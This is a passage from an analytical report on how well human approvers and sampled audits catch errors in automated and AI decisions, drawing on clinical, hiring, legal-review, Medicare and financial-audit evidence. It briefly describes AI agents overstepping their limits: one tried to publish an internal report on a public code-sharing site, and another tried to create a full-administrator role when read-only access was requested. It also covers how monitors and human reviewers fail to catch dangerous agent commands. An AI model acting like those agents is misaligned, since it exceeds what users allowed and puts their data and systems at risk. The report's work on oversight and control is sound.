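A more recent randomised trial tested whether training protects doctors from the same bias when they use a language model. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes 50 physicians who first learned what such models can do and how to check their outputs, then worked through six cases. Half received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other half received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. All of them could ignore the model. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a mean diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second.

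Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the drop in accuracy was probably concentrated in those three. If accuracy on the other three did not change, it fell by about 23 percentage points on the cases with errors. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its score, so the trial doesn't show that physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done without advice.

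*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer can therefore approve an error she would have avoided by deciding on her own.

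However, clinicians sometimes fail to use a model's good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a working clinic. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. We can't tell from this how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught, but they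 could question and examine the patient themselves, which radiologists looking at a mammogram cannot do.

### Recruiters and lenders who receive biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers trained two systems on laboratory data from about 500 people. They designed the first to be fair with respect to gender and nationality, and optimised the second only for accuracy. The second system favoured men and Germans. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, some with a recommendation from one of the systems and some without.

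The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. With the discriminatory system, their choices shifted against women and Italians. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected the outcome. In interviews, many put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

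The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, reported earlier that participants "largely ignored AI advice". This poses the same problem for oversight as automation bias, although the two seem to conflict. To catch errors, a reviewer has to override bad advice more often than good advice. If the retailer's staff rejected 30% of the system's decisions regardless of whether they were right, they would stop 30 wrong refunds a day and 2,970 correct ones.

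Discrimination is also particularly hard to catch one decision at a time. A recruiter who sees the system recommend a man over a similar woman may find the choice reasonable, and it may be. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations, as an auditor would. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the combined outcomes of people and AI, and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

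### Why approvers miss errors

Approval fatigue, the most familiar explanation for missed errors, cannot be the main reason the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed dangerous commands. They missed about 83% of them even early in a session. Their catch rate did drop from 17% to 5%, which fits fatigue, but keeping every tester fresh would have raised the overall rate only from 13.6% to about 17%.

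Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how fatigue could make more oversight less safe. The simulated reviewer catches this share of dangerous actions:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled and C is the number she can handle before she tires. If C is 25, she catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each further request until she catches only 20%. Turan applied this formula to 125 difficult actions. When the system escalated all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they reached her.

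Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve is also generous to reviewers, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands when fresh than Turan's reviewer does when exhausted.

Even approvers who are not tired can miss errors when errors are rare. The EDPS notes that operators become less vigilant when a system seldom fails. This may be a reasonable choice rather than a lapse in discipline. If one command in 10,000 is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read, a user must read for about 28 hours, on average, to find one harmful command. She may decide that her time is better spent elsewhere, particularly if most mistakes are easy to undo.

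| Study | Reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | Wrong cases in which the reviewer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

People did best where errors were most common, but these studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to rarity alone. Yan's data are also evidence against the simple explanation that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the safest actions and asked people about only ten, seven of which were overreach. These people blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the group for whom 7 in 18 actions were overreach.

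The radiologists' errors probably came more from anchoring. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to look for reasons to agree with it instead of starting from the evidence. This can happen on the first case of the day and when errors are common. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that users defer more to an algorithm when its output takes more effort to confirm.

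Sometimes the approver can't catch an error because she can't see the evidence of it. If the retailer's approval screen doesn't show the file with the courier's signature, the claim for the laptop looks fine. Developers have a similar problem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% expressed doubt that agents do what they claim to be doing. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Another said that when several agents work at once, "you can't really perceive" what instructions they are following.

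Time pressure does more harm when approvers lack information, because they need time to look for it. The EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to judge a post that an automated system has flagged. But eight seconds was enough for the people in Yan's study to block most of the overreach, because everything they needed was on the screen. A minute may be too short for the retailer's staff if they need two minutes to find the courier's file.

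These causes can occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little training, the outputs were hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Giving advisers more time would not have helped where managers forbade overrides.

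### Remedies for weak approval

The direct evidence for countering fatigue by asking people to approve fewer actions is disappointing. One group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

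Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Eighteen requests are also too few to test a remedy for fatigue. Reducing 500 requests a day to five could still help a great deal, and Turan's model suggests why. But the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that fewer requests alone are unlikely to turn a poor reviewer into a good one.

To prevent anchoring, an organisation can have people decide before they see the AI's answer, as in the studies that Green cites. The EDPS gives the example of radiologists who assess an image before the system shows its recommendation. The approver can then compare her answer with the AI's and look again where they differ.

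If deciding first took the retailer's staff five minutes per claim, the retailer would need about 104 people for all 10,000 claims, but about five for the 500 escalated ones. The method also seems unlikely to work for a coding agent's individual commands, because a user can't decide beforehand what the next command should be without doing much of the agent's job.

Airport security deals with the rarity of real threats by adding fake ones. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners alert but doesn't quantify the effect. The retailer could similarly mix 100 invented bad claims into each day's 10,000. Reviewing them at a minute each would add less than two hours of work across the whole team, and the results would show each approver's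 catch rate. A software company could plant errors as Anthropic did, by changing only the text of a request.

Planting 100 claims would still leave 98% of the queue correct, so any benefit would probably come more from the feedback than from making errors more common. Feedback would help because approvers rarely learn about the mistakes they let through. The planted claims would also have to resemble real errors, or staff would learn to spot only the planted ones.

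Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations made non-experts' decisions fairer in a simulated parole exercise. But the EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations led to worse choices. A fluent explanation can make a bad answer more convincing, which is one reason Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated approver.

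An organisation could instead add a second reviewer. Two people who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%, but two who each catch 13.6% would catch only about 25%, for twice the labour. Both figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The EDPS suggests having both decide without seeing the other's answer, so that the second does not defer to the first.

People may also do better if they review plans instead of individual steps, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. A user reviewing a plan makes one decision while it is still easy to change course, and she can base it on what she knows about her own goals. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that asked clarifying questions completed up to 74% more tasks than agents that could not. This supports involving people early, but the research measured task completion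 rather than whether people prevented dangerous actions.

A plan also can't show what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to create a role with full administrative control. A person could have approved a sensible plan for either job. The automated approver stopped both actions when the agent attempted them, so reviewing plans seems to work better alongside checks on individual steps than in place of them.

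### Where approvers do well

Human approvers have an advantage when they have information that the system lacks. Wang and colleagues argue that users know what they want, while a model can only infer it. For example, a user usually knows whether they care about an old timesheet, but an automated approver cannot tell. A case study of credit lending by the German research institute HIIG also finds human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases.

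Professionals can also correct an algorithm when they have their own evidence about the person concerned. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. The physicians in Utah, who wanted more information before signing 9% of the AI's recommended renewals, also used their professional knowledge of what a safe renewal requires. We don't know how many errors these professionals missed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from either example.

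Practice with a system is not enough to teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to do so even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The retailer could create the conditions in which people seem to do better by sending staff only the 500 escalated claims a day, showing them the courier's file, and asking for their own decision before revealing the system's. If those claims included 40 of the day's 100 errors and staff caught 70% of them, they would stop 28 wrong refunds in about 42 hours of work. Approvers with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers would stop only 14, and reviewing all 10,000 claims would take them 167 hours. Reviewing only the escalated claims would still let 72 wrong refunds take effect, 60 of them on claims nobody had reviewed.

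## What a sampled audit can find and repair

The retailer needs an audit to find the wrong refunds on claims that nobody reviewed. How much the audit finds depends mainly on how many bad decisions there are and whether they share a cause.

Suppose ten of the retailer's 10,000 daily decisions are disastrous, each paying out a hundred times what the customer spent. Auditors examine a random 5% of the day's decisions, or 500. Each disastrous decision has a 95% chance of being missed, so the auditors miss all ten on about 60% of days (0.95¹⁰).

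Suppose that 200 decisions share the same fault, such as a failure to open the courier's file. The chance that a 5% sample misses all 200 is about 0.95²⁰⁰, or one in 30,000. On average the sample will contain ten of them, which should be enough for an auditor to notice what they have in common.

If auditors sample a share s of all decisions and k decisions are bad, the probability that they miss every bad one is about (1 − s)ᵏ. When k is small, even a large sample may miss them all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten disasters, the retailer would have to audit about 26% of its claims, or 95% of them if there were only one disaster.

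Auditing for longer also makes finding a disaster more likely, but more disasters take effect in the meantime. If ten happen every day, the auditors will find their first after two and a half days on average, by which time about 25 will have taken effect.

### What a clean sample shows

If auditors check 200 random decisions and find nothing wrong, the error rate may still be well above zero. Let p be the error rate. The chance that one random decision is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, we ask which rate would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

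(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming that none of their keyhole operations had ended in death. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to more than 30 cases, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate when n is large.

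| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions a day, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Finding no errors in a day's sample of 200 therefore doesn't rule out more errors than the retailer actually makes. If the true error rate is 1%, about one such sample in seven will contain no errors. Ruling out ten disasters a day takes 3,000 clean decisions, or 15 days of auditing at 200 a day. This matters to anyone who wants to widen the system's scope based on a short record.

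The rule assumes that the auditors chose the decisions at random, that the system did not change in the meantime and that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80% of errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × n), or about 1.9% for 200 decisions.

Finding a few errors leaves similar uncertainty. Two errors in 200 sampled decisions suggest an error rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or from 12 to 360 wrong decisions a day. After 20 days, with 40 errors in 4,000 sampled decisions, the interval narrows to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

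This precision depends on the number of decisions in the sample and hardly at all on the percentage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* imagines an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. The weekly sample would grow from 100 decisions to 250, so the insurer would know its error rate more precisely than before. The article treats the change as a weakening of oversight, and it is right in that any particular wrong decision is now half as likely to reach a reviewer, and 4,750 decisions a week go unread instead of 900. Reviewers may therefore correct very few of the errors, even with a sample large enough to measure the error rate well.

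### Choosing what to sample

In a simple random sample, every decision is equally likely to be selected, and the retailer's auditors will spend most of their time on ordinary claims that the system decided correctly. In a stratified sample, they divide the decisions into groups and draw at random from each, which guarantees that they see some of the less common kinds. In a risk-weighted sample, they select a larger share of the decisions that seem more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were.

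Suppose the retailer has stopped escalating claims and lets every decision take effect. Its old escalation rules still flag 500 claims a day as risky, and these contain 40 of the day's 100 errors. Over ten days there are 5,000 risky claims and 95,000 ordinary ones. The auditors sample 1,000 from each group and find 80 errors among the risky claims and six among the ordinary ones.

They can't simply divide 86 errors by 2,000 claims, which would give an error rate of 4.3%, because they looked much harder where errors were common. They must first scale each group back to its full size:

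- Risky claims: 80 ÷ 1,000 × 5,000 = 400 errors
- Ordinary claims: 6 ÷ 1,000 × 95,000 = 570 errors

The total is 970 errors in 100,000 decisions, or 0.97%. Counting each error found among the risky claims as five, and each one found among the ordinary claims as 95, gives the same total. Each weight is 1 divided by the decision's chance of selection.

The risk-weighted sample gave the auditors 86 errors to learn from, while a simple random sample of 2,000 would have given them about 20. The risk-weighted estimate of the overall error rate is only slightly less precise. Most of its uncertainty comes from the ordinary claims. If the auditors had happened to find nine errors among those claims instead of six, the estimated total would have risen from 970 to 1,255.

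Every decision, including those on ordinary claims, needs some chance of entering the sample. Ordinary claims contain most of the errors, and the rules for identifying risk are themselves guesses. If a new kind of fraud uses small claims that look routine, auditors who read only claims flagged as risky will never see it, and nothing in their results will show that the rules need changing. The weighting also fails, because a decision with no chance of selection would need a weight of 1 divided by zero.

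Auditors can also sample more heavily when something changes. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests doing so after a model update, a rise in complaints or a launch in a new market, since problems can arise before the next quarterly review.

### Approval and audit compared

Let c be the approvers' catch rate. Approval stops a share c of all errors. An audit can correct an error only if it samples the decision, the auditor recognises the error and someone can still put it right:

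share repaired = s × a × r

Here s is the share of decisions sampled, a is the share of errors in the sample that auditors catch, and r is the share of caught errors that can still be repaired. If the retailer samples 2% of decisions, its auditors catch 90% of the errors they see, and staff can reverse 80% of those, then the audit repairs 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.4%, of all errors, which is between one and two a day.

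An audit of 2% of decisions cannot repair more than 2% of errors, however good the auditors are. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, would catch a far larger share. The case for auditing therefore depends almost entirely on preventing future errors.

In one case, the audit prevents or repairs more errors than human approval would. The courier-file fault causes 25 of the 100 errors a day, and the auditors find it and engineers fix it by the end of the tenth day. Over 30 days, the fix prevents 25 × 20, or 500, errors. The audit also repairs about 1.4%, or 36, of the 2,500 errors that still occur, for a total of 536. Approvers with a 13.6% catch rate would stop 408 of the 3,000 errors in the same period.

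For the ten disastrous refunds a day alone, approval works better than audit if each refund has a different cause and goes to an account that closes within the hour. The audit can't recover the money, so r is zero, and fixing one cause doesn't prevent the next disaster, so the audit saves nothing over 30 days. The same weak approvers would stop about 41 of the 300 disasters if they did no worse on these than on other errors.

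| Errors stopped, repaired or prevented in 30 days | 3,000 errors, a quarter from one fault | 300 disasters with unrelated causes |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers who catch 13.6% | 408 | 41 |
| Approvers who catch 70% | 2,100 | 210 |
| Audit of 200 decisions a day | 536 | 0 |

In the first case, the audit is better only if the approvers catch less than about 18% of errors. Over a year, the break-even point rises to about 25% because the fix keeps working.

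The formula slightly understates the value of approval, because a retailer can also learn from rejected claims. If someone studies the rejections, approvers who catch 70 errors a day provide much more evidence about faults than an audit sample containing two errors. But many of their rejections are mistaken, and the errors they miss don't appear among the rejections at all.

### Legal document review

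Lawyers have sampled the results of automated decisions for well over a decade. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read those that rank highest, and the software learns from which ones they mark relevant. When relevant documents become scarce, the reviewers leave the rest unread.

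The usual check is the *elusion test*. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the software discarded and work out what share is relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used review program, calls this share the "error rate of the discard pile". The lawyers can then estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

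The test is popular partly because relevant documents are often rare. When they are, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough relevant documents for a useful estimate of recall, according to ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

But the elusion test assumes that the people who read the other documents made no mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents.

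| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| People marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Software discarded | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the discarded documents would estimate that the review found 250,000 relevant documents and missed 80,000, a recall of 76%. With all three groups included, the review found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%. In this example, people missed almost four times as many relevant documents as the software did.

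Real reviews show similar gaps. The ACEDS article reports that O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024 on 169,000 documents from a real case. The elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in the instances the article cites, including one where it gave 91% instead of 55%. The article also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which the elusion test gave a recall of 100%. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, recall was 64%. The software's discarded pile had appeared to contain no relevant documents because contract reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant ones before they could reach it.

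Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for a company that provides such services and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But judges in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices accepted the argument. They refused to let defendants rely on an elusion test alone and ordered samples from all the groups.

Having people read every document may not achieve better recall than 64%, because they would miss some relevant documents too. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) proposes mixing blind assessments into a software-assisted review, so that lawyers can compare its recall with what exhaustive human reading would have achieved. It argues that recall estimates are useful only for such comparisons, and that validation in real lawsuits seldom meets the conditions for one. In the Redgrave result, the losses came from documents that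 people had read, which at least suggests that reading everything would not solve the problem.

The retailer could make the same mistake by auditing only the 9,500 claims that its system decides alone. If staff catch 70% of the 40 daily errors among the escalated claims, they will approve the other 12, and the audit will miss them. The retailer also needs to sample the claims that staff decided, both approved and rejected.

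### Medicare before and after payment

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people and some people with disabilities, must decide whether to pay each of over a billion claims a year in its traditional programme alone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, checks claims before payment, audits a random sample and recovers money paid in error.

The random audit estimates how much Medicare pays improperly. For fiscal year 2026, the estimate was 7.32% of payments, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). The year before, it was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* warns against treating these figures as estimates of fraud, because a payment also counts as improper if, for example, a signature is missing from an otherwise valid claim.

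CMS calls recovering money after payment "pay and chase". CMS's *Crushing Fraud* explains that this often fails because the provider may have spent the money or disappeared by the time an auditor identifies a bad payment. This delay lowers r in the formula above. In 2025, CMS collected $371 million through reviews after payment, little more than 1% of the estimated improper payments for that fiscal year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and many improper payments only lacked paperwork.

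The agency has therefore tried to stop more payments in advance. CMS (2026) says it saved Medicare $41.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, including $28.4 billion (68%) from avoiding costs and $6.3 billion from recoveries. In November 2026 it proposed rules that would go further towards early intervention, as described in Hospice News' *CMS Seeks to Expand Authority With Program Integrity Proposed Rule* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

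Little of the money in these figures comes from people checking claims before payment, so the figures favour human approval less than they might seem to. The most detailed breakdown, in CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025), covers the previous year. Its categories add up to the following totals.

| Method | Estimated savings, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|
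| Barring or deactivating providers | $12.4 billion |
| Finding another insurer that should pay, before payment | $6.9 billion |
| Recovering money that another insurer should have paid | $2.9 billion |
| Automatic denials by software rules | $1.9 billion |
| Contractors' reviews after payment | $0.67 billion |
| Other reviews before payment, including prior authorisation of equipment | $0.16 billion |

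The reviews before payment saved less than a quarter as much as the reviews afterwards. This doesn't prove that the earlier reviews are less efficient, because the figures don't show how many hours each type took, and providers who expect a check may never submit a bad claim. The largest figure, the savings from barring providers, is the least certain because it depends on an estimate of what they would have billed.

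CMS does require advance approval for some services with a history of overuse, including certain wheelchairs and cosmetic procedures. It reviewed about 600,000 such requests in the 2024 fiscal year and refused 27% of those for equipment and 21% of those for hospital outpatient services. For everything else it relies heavily on software. ExecutiveGov's *Messick* describes more than 300 models that flag unusual billing for investigators, with analysts making the final decisions that affect payment. CMS can also suspend a provider's payments while it investigates, and was holding $5.7 billion in suspended payments at the end of 2025. Suspension keeps the money recoverable, but honest providers under investigation have to wait to be paid.

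CMS uses the random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a separate programme, Targeted Probe and Educate, to correct errors. The programme selects providers whose claims are often denied or whose billing is unusual, reviews 20 to 40 claims from each and teaches them what they did wrong, for up to three rounds. Even 40 clean claims would show only that a provider's error rate is probably below about 7%, so the programme is better at finding habits to correct than at proving that a provider has improved.

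It is harder to tell whether auditing lowers future errors. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* (Ciolek, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 17.2% to 11.8% in a year. Auditing and education may have contributed, but the facilities could have improved their paperwork for other reasons.

### Auditors' mistakes and late results

Auditors make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the retailer's auditors catch 90% of wrong decisions but also mark 1% of correct ones as wrong. In 4,000 decisions with 40 real errors, they would find 36 of them and report about 40 false ones. The measured error rate would be 1.9%, almost double the true rate. If the retailer knows how often its auditors err, it can correct the result:

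true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, (1.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives the true rate, about 1%. To estimate how often its auditors err, the retailer could ask experienced staff to re-examine some of the same claims without seeing the first verdict. They would need to recheck claims the auditor passed as well as those she marked wrong. Forrest's ACEDS article notes that reviewers may be biased if they know that every document they are reviewing has already been judged irrelevant. An auditor who knows that the system approved a claim could be biased in the same way.

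Sometimes the auditor can't tell whether a decision was right. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) says that for most improper payments, reviewers couldn't decide whether the payment was proper because documents were missing or inadequate. Counting all such cases as errors can make a system look worse than it is, while leaving them out could hide real errors. If the retailer's auditors found two wrong refunds in 200 and five more with no courier's file, the error rate could be from 1% to 3.5%, so they should report the five separately.

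Other errors become visible only later. A refund claim may look valid the next morning and prove false a month later, when the same customer reports a third missing laptop. An early audit will miss this, but by the time of a late audit, the system it describes may no longer be in use. The claims behind Medicare's 2026 estimate date from July 2024 to June 2025, so the results arrived 16 to 28 months after the claims. Hospice News points out that these claims predate many of the agency's recent measures against fraud, so the estimate can't show whether those measures worked. The retailer could audit each sample the next day, while it can still recover most of the money, and check the same claims again after three months.

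### People outside the sample

A 2% audit leaves about 98 of the day's 100 errors without individual correction. An accurate estimate of how often the system wrongly refuses refunds does not help a customer whose refund it wrongly refused. Searching past decisions for a shared fault does not help someone whose case went wrong for an unrelated reason.

Appeals can reach some of these people. If 60 of the day's 100 errors are wrongful refusals, 30% of those customers appeal, and staff decide every appeal correctly, 18 customers a day get their money. A random sample of 200 would contain only one or two wrongful refusals. Appeals also give auditors evidence with little effort, because the customer identifies the suspect decision and often supplies missing facts. A cluster of appeals about one courier could lead auditors to a fault before the random sample does.

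But the other 42 customers would get nothing, the weakness Green identifies in such safeguards. Nobody appeals against a refund they should not have received, so the retailer would not learn about the 40 wrongful payments from appeals.

The share of appeals that succeed is therefore not an error rate. In *Medicare's new approach to halting fraud is paying off* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), two of CMS's leaders write that the agency suspended 808 home health and hospice providers and that investigations upheld 80% of the suspensions providers challenged. They present this as proof of good data, but it also means that one in five challenged suspensions was not upheld. We can't apply either figure to all 808, because they don't say how many providers challenged their suspensions, and those with the strongest cases were probably more likely to do so.

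A random audit can show how many wrongful refusals go unappealed. Over 20 days, the retailer's sample of 4,000 decisions would contain about 24 wrongful refusals. If only seven of those customers had appealed, the retailer would know that roughly 30% of wrongly refused customers were appealing. It could then explain in writing how to appeal whenever it refuses a claim, and use later samples to check whether the share had risen.

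## What an audit must verify

Suppose the retailer has fixed the system's common faults and now worries mainly about refunds far larger than the purchase price, such as $40,000 for a $400 laptop. The system proposes one about every two months. A filter blocks any proposed refund that exceeds the price the customer paid. An engineer switches the filter off during a software update and forgets to switch it back on, leaving it off for six weeks.

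In those six weeks the system makes 420,000 decisions. Auditors read 200 a day, or 8,400 in all, and find every one correct. The system had about an even chance of proposing no oversized refund, and if it did propose one, a 2% sample would probably have missed it. If everything else was in order, the system would pass an audit of decisions alone about 99% of the time with that 2% sample. Auditors who read all 420,000 would still pass it about half the time.

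The system should fail the audit. The retailer was relying on the filter to stop a rare and expensive mistake, and for six weeks nothing would have stopped it. The sample was clean because of what the system happened to propose, which could be different next month.

Financial auditors have long had to test a control directly before concluding that it works. Finding no errors in the accounts is not enough. This rule is in *AS 2201*, the standard on controls over financial reporting from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, the seriousness of a weakness depends on what it could let through, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

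Control failures are also easier to find than the errors they allow. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that a payment with no recorded approval may still be proper, so controls usually fail more often than errors occur. The retailer's filter checked none of the 420,000 claims, although probably no more than one or two were wrong. An auditor who looked for the filter's result in each sampled file would have noticed the problem in the first one.

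### The log and the sample

An auditor samples decisions from the log, so her sample will never include a claim that the system paid without recording it. To check that the log is complete, she needs a record that the system does not write, such as the retailer's bank statement. If the bank paid 8,040 refunds on a day when the log shows 8,000, someone has to explain the other 40. Refusals don't appear on the bank statement, so to find unlogged ones she would compare the log with the claims that customers submitted.

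The auditor should draw the sample herself. If the refund team chose the files, it could leave out the embarrassing ones, and even an honest team might skip messy claims. The PCAOB requires that every item have a chance of being selected, and the sample should ideally be drawn from the whole period under audit. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them.

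Sometimes nobody can find the file for a claim the auditor has selected. If she is estimating an error rate, she can report missing files separately, but in a test of controls the PCAOB tells her ordinarily to count each one as a failure. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing the evidence.

The auditor should judge each claim before she sees what the system decided, or she may anchor on its answer as approvers do. A refund file usually shows whether the money went out, so someone else has to remove the outcome first. The sample also has to include refusals as well as payments.

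### Design and operation of controls

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because it did not operate as designed. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would prevent the error if everyone followed it properly. The retailer's filter compares each payment separately with the purchase price, so it would allow ten payments of $400 on the same order while working as its designers intended.

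Auditors often look for such gaps with a *walkthrough*, in which they follow one transaction from start to finish and question staff at each important step. Following a single laptop claim from the customer's message to the payment by the bank could reveal that nothing checks for repeated payments. The PCAOB considers walkthroughs ordinarily sufficient for judging how controls are designed.

*Operating effectiveness* is whether the control worked as designed throughout the period. The filter was well designed for single payments, but it did not operate for six weeks. The PCAOB also counts a control as deficient in operation if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively.

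Companies that sell cloud computing and similar services often give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses their controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), a Type 1 report covers whether the company described its controls fairly and designed them suitably. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, and lists the auditor's tests and results. Wolters Kluwer (2022) says Type 1 applies to a single date and Type 2 to a period, usually six to twelve months.

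A Type 1 report on the retailer, dated the day before the software update, could correctly state that the filter existed and was well designed, but it would not cover the next six weeks, when the filter was off. A Type 2 report covering six months should reveal the outage. An auditor who checked the filter's settings on ten randomly chosen days in that period would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one day when it was off.

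The American audit of financial controls is less strict on this point than a Type 2 report. Its opinion applies to a single date at the end of the year, and the PCAOB accepts evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before that date. If the retailer repaired its filter in April, an auditor could still give a clean opinion in December. That makes sense if investors mainly want to know whether they can trust the annual accounts, but it would be a poor rule for automated decisions, because each one takes effect the day the system makes it.

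The PCAOB lists four ways to test a control and ranks them by how much evidence they usually provide, from inquiry (the least) to re-performance (the most).

| Method | At the retailer, the auditor | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the head of refunds whether the filter is on | He may think it is on because nobody has told him otherwise |
| Observation | Watches the filter block a claim | It may have been off until last week |
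| Inspection | Reads the history of the filter's settings and its result for each sampled claim | The filter may be running but blocking nothing |
| Re-performance | Applies the filter's rule to past claims herself, or submits test claims | Past claims may include none that the filter should have blocked, and test claims show only how it works today |

Inquiry alone is never enough evidence that a control is effective. Managers may have reasons to give a favourable answer, and even honest managers can be mistaken. The engineer who switched off the filter believed it was on again, and everyone he worked with would have told the auditor the same. Each of the other methods also has gaps, so auditors usually combine them.

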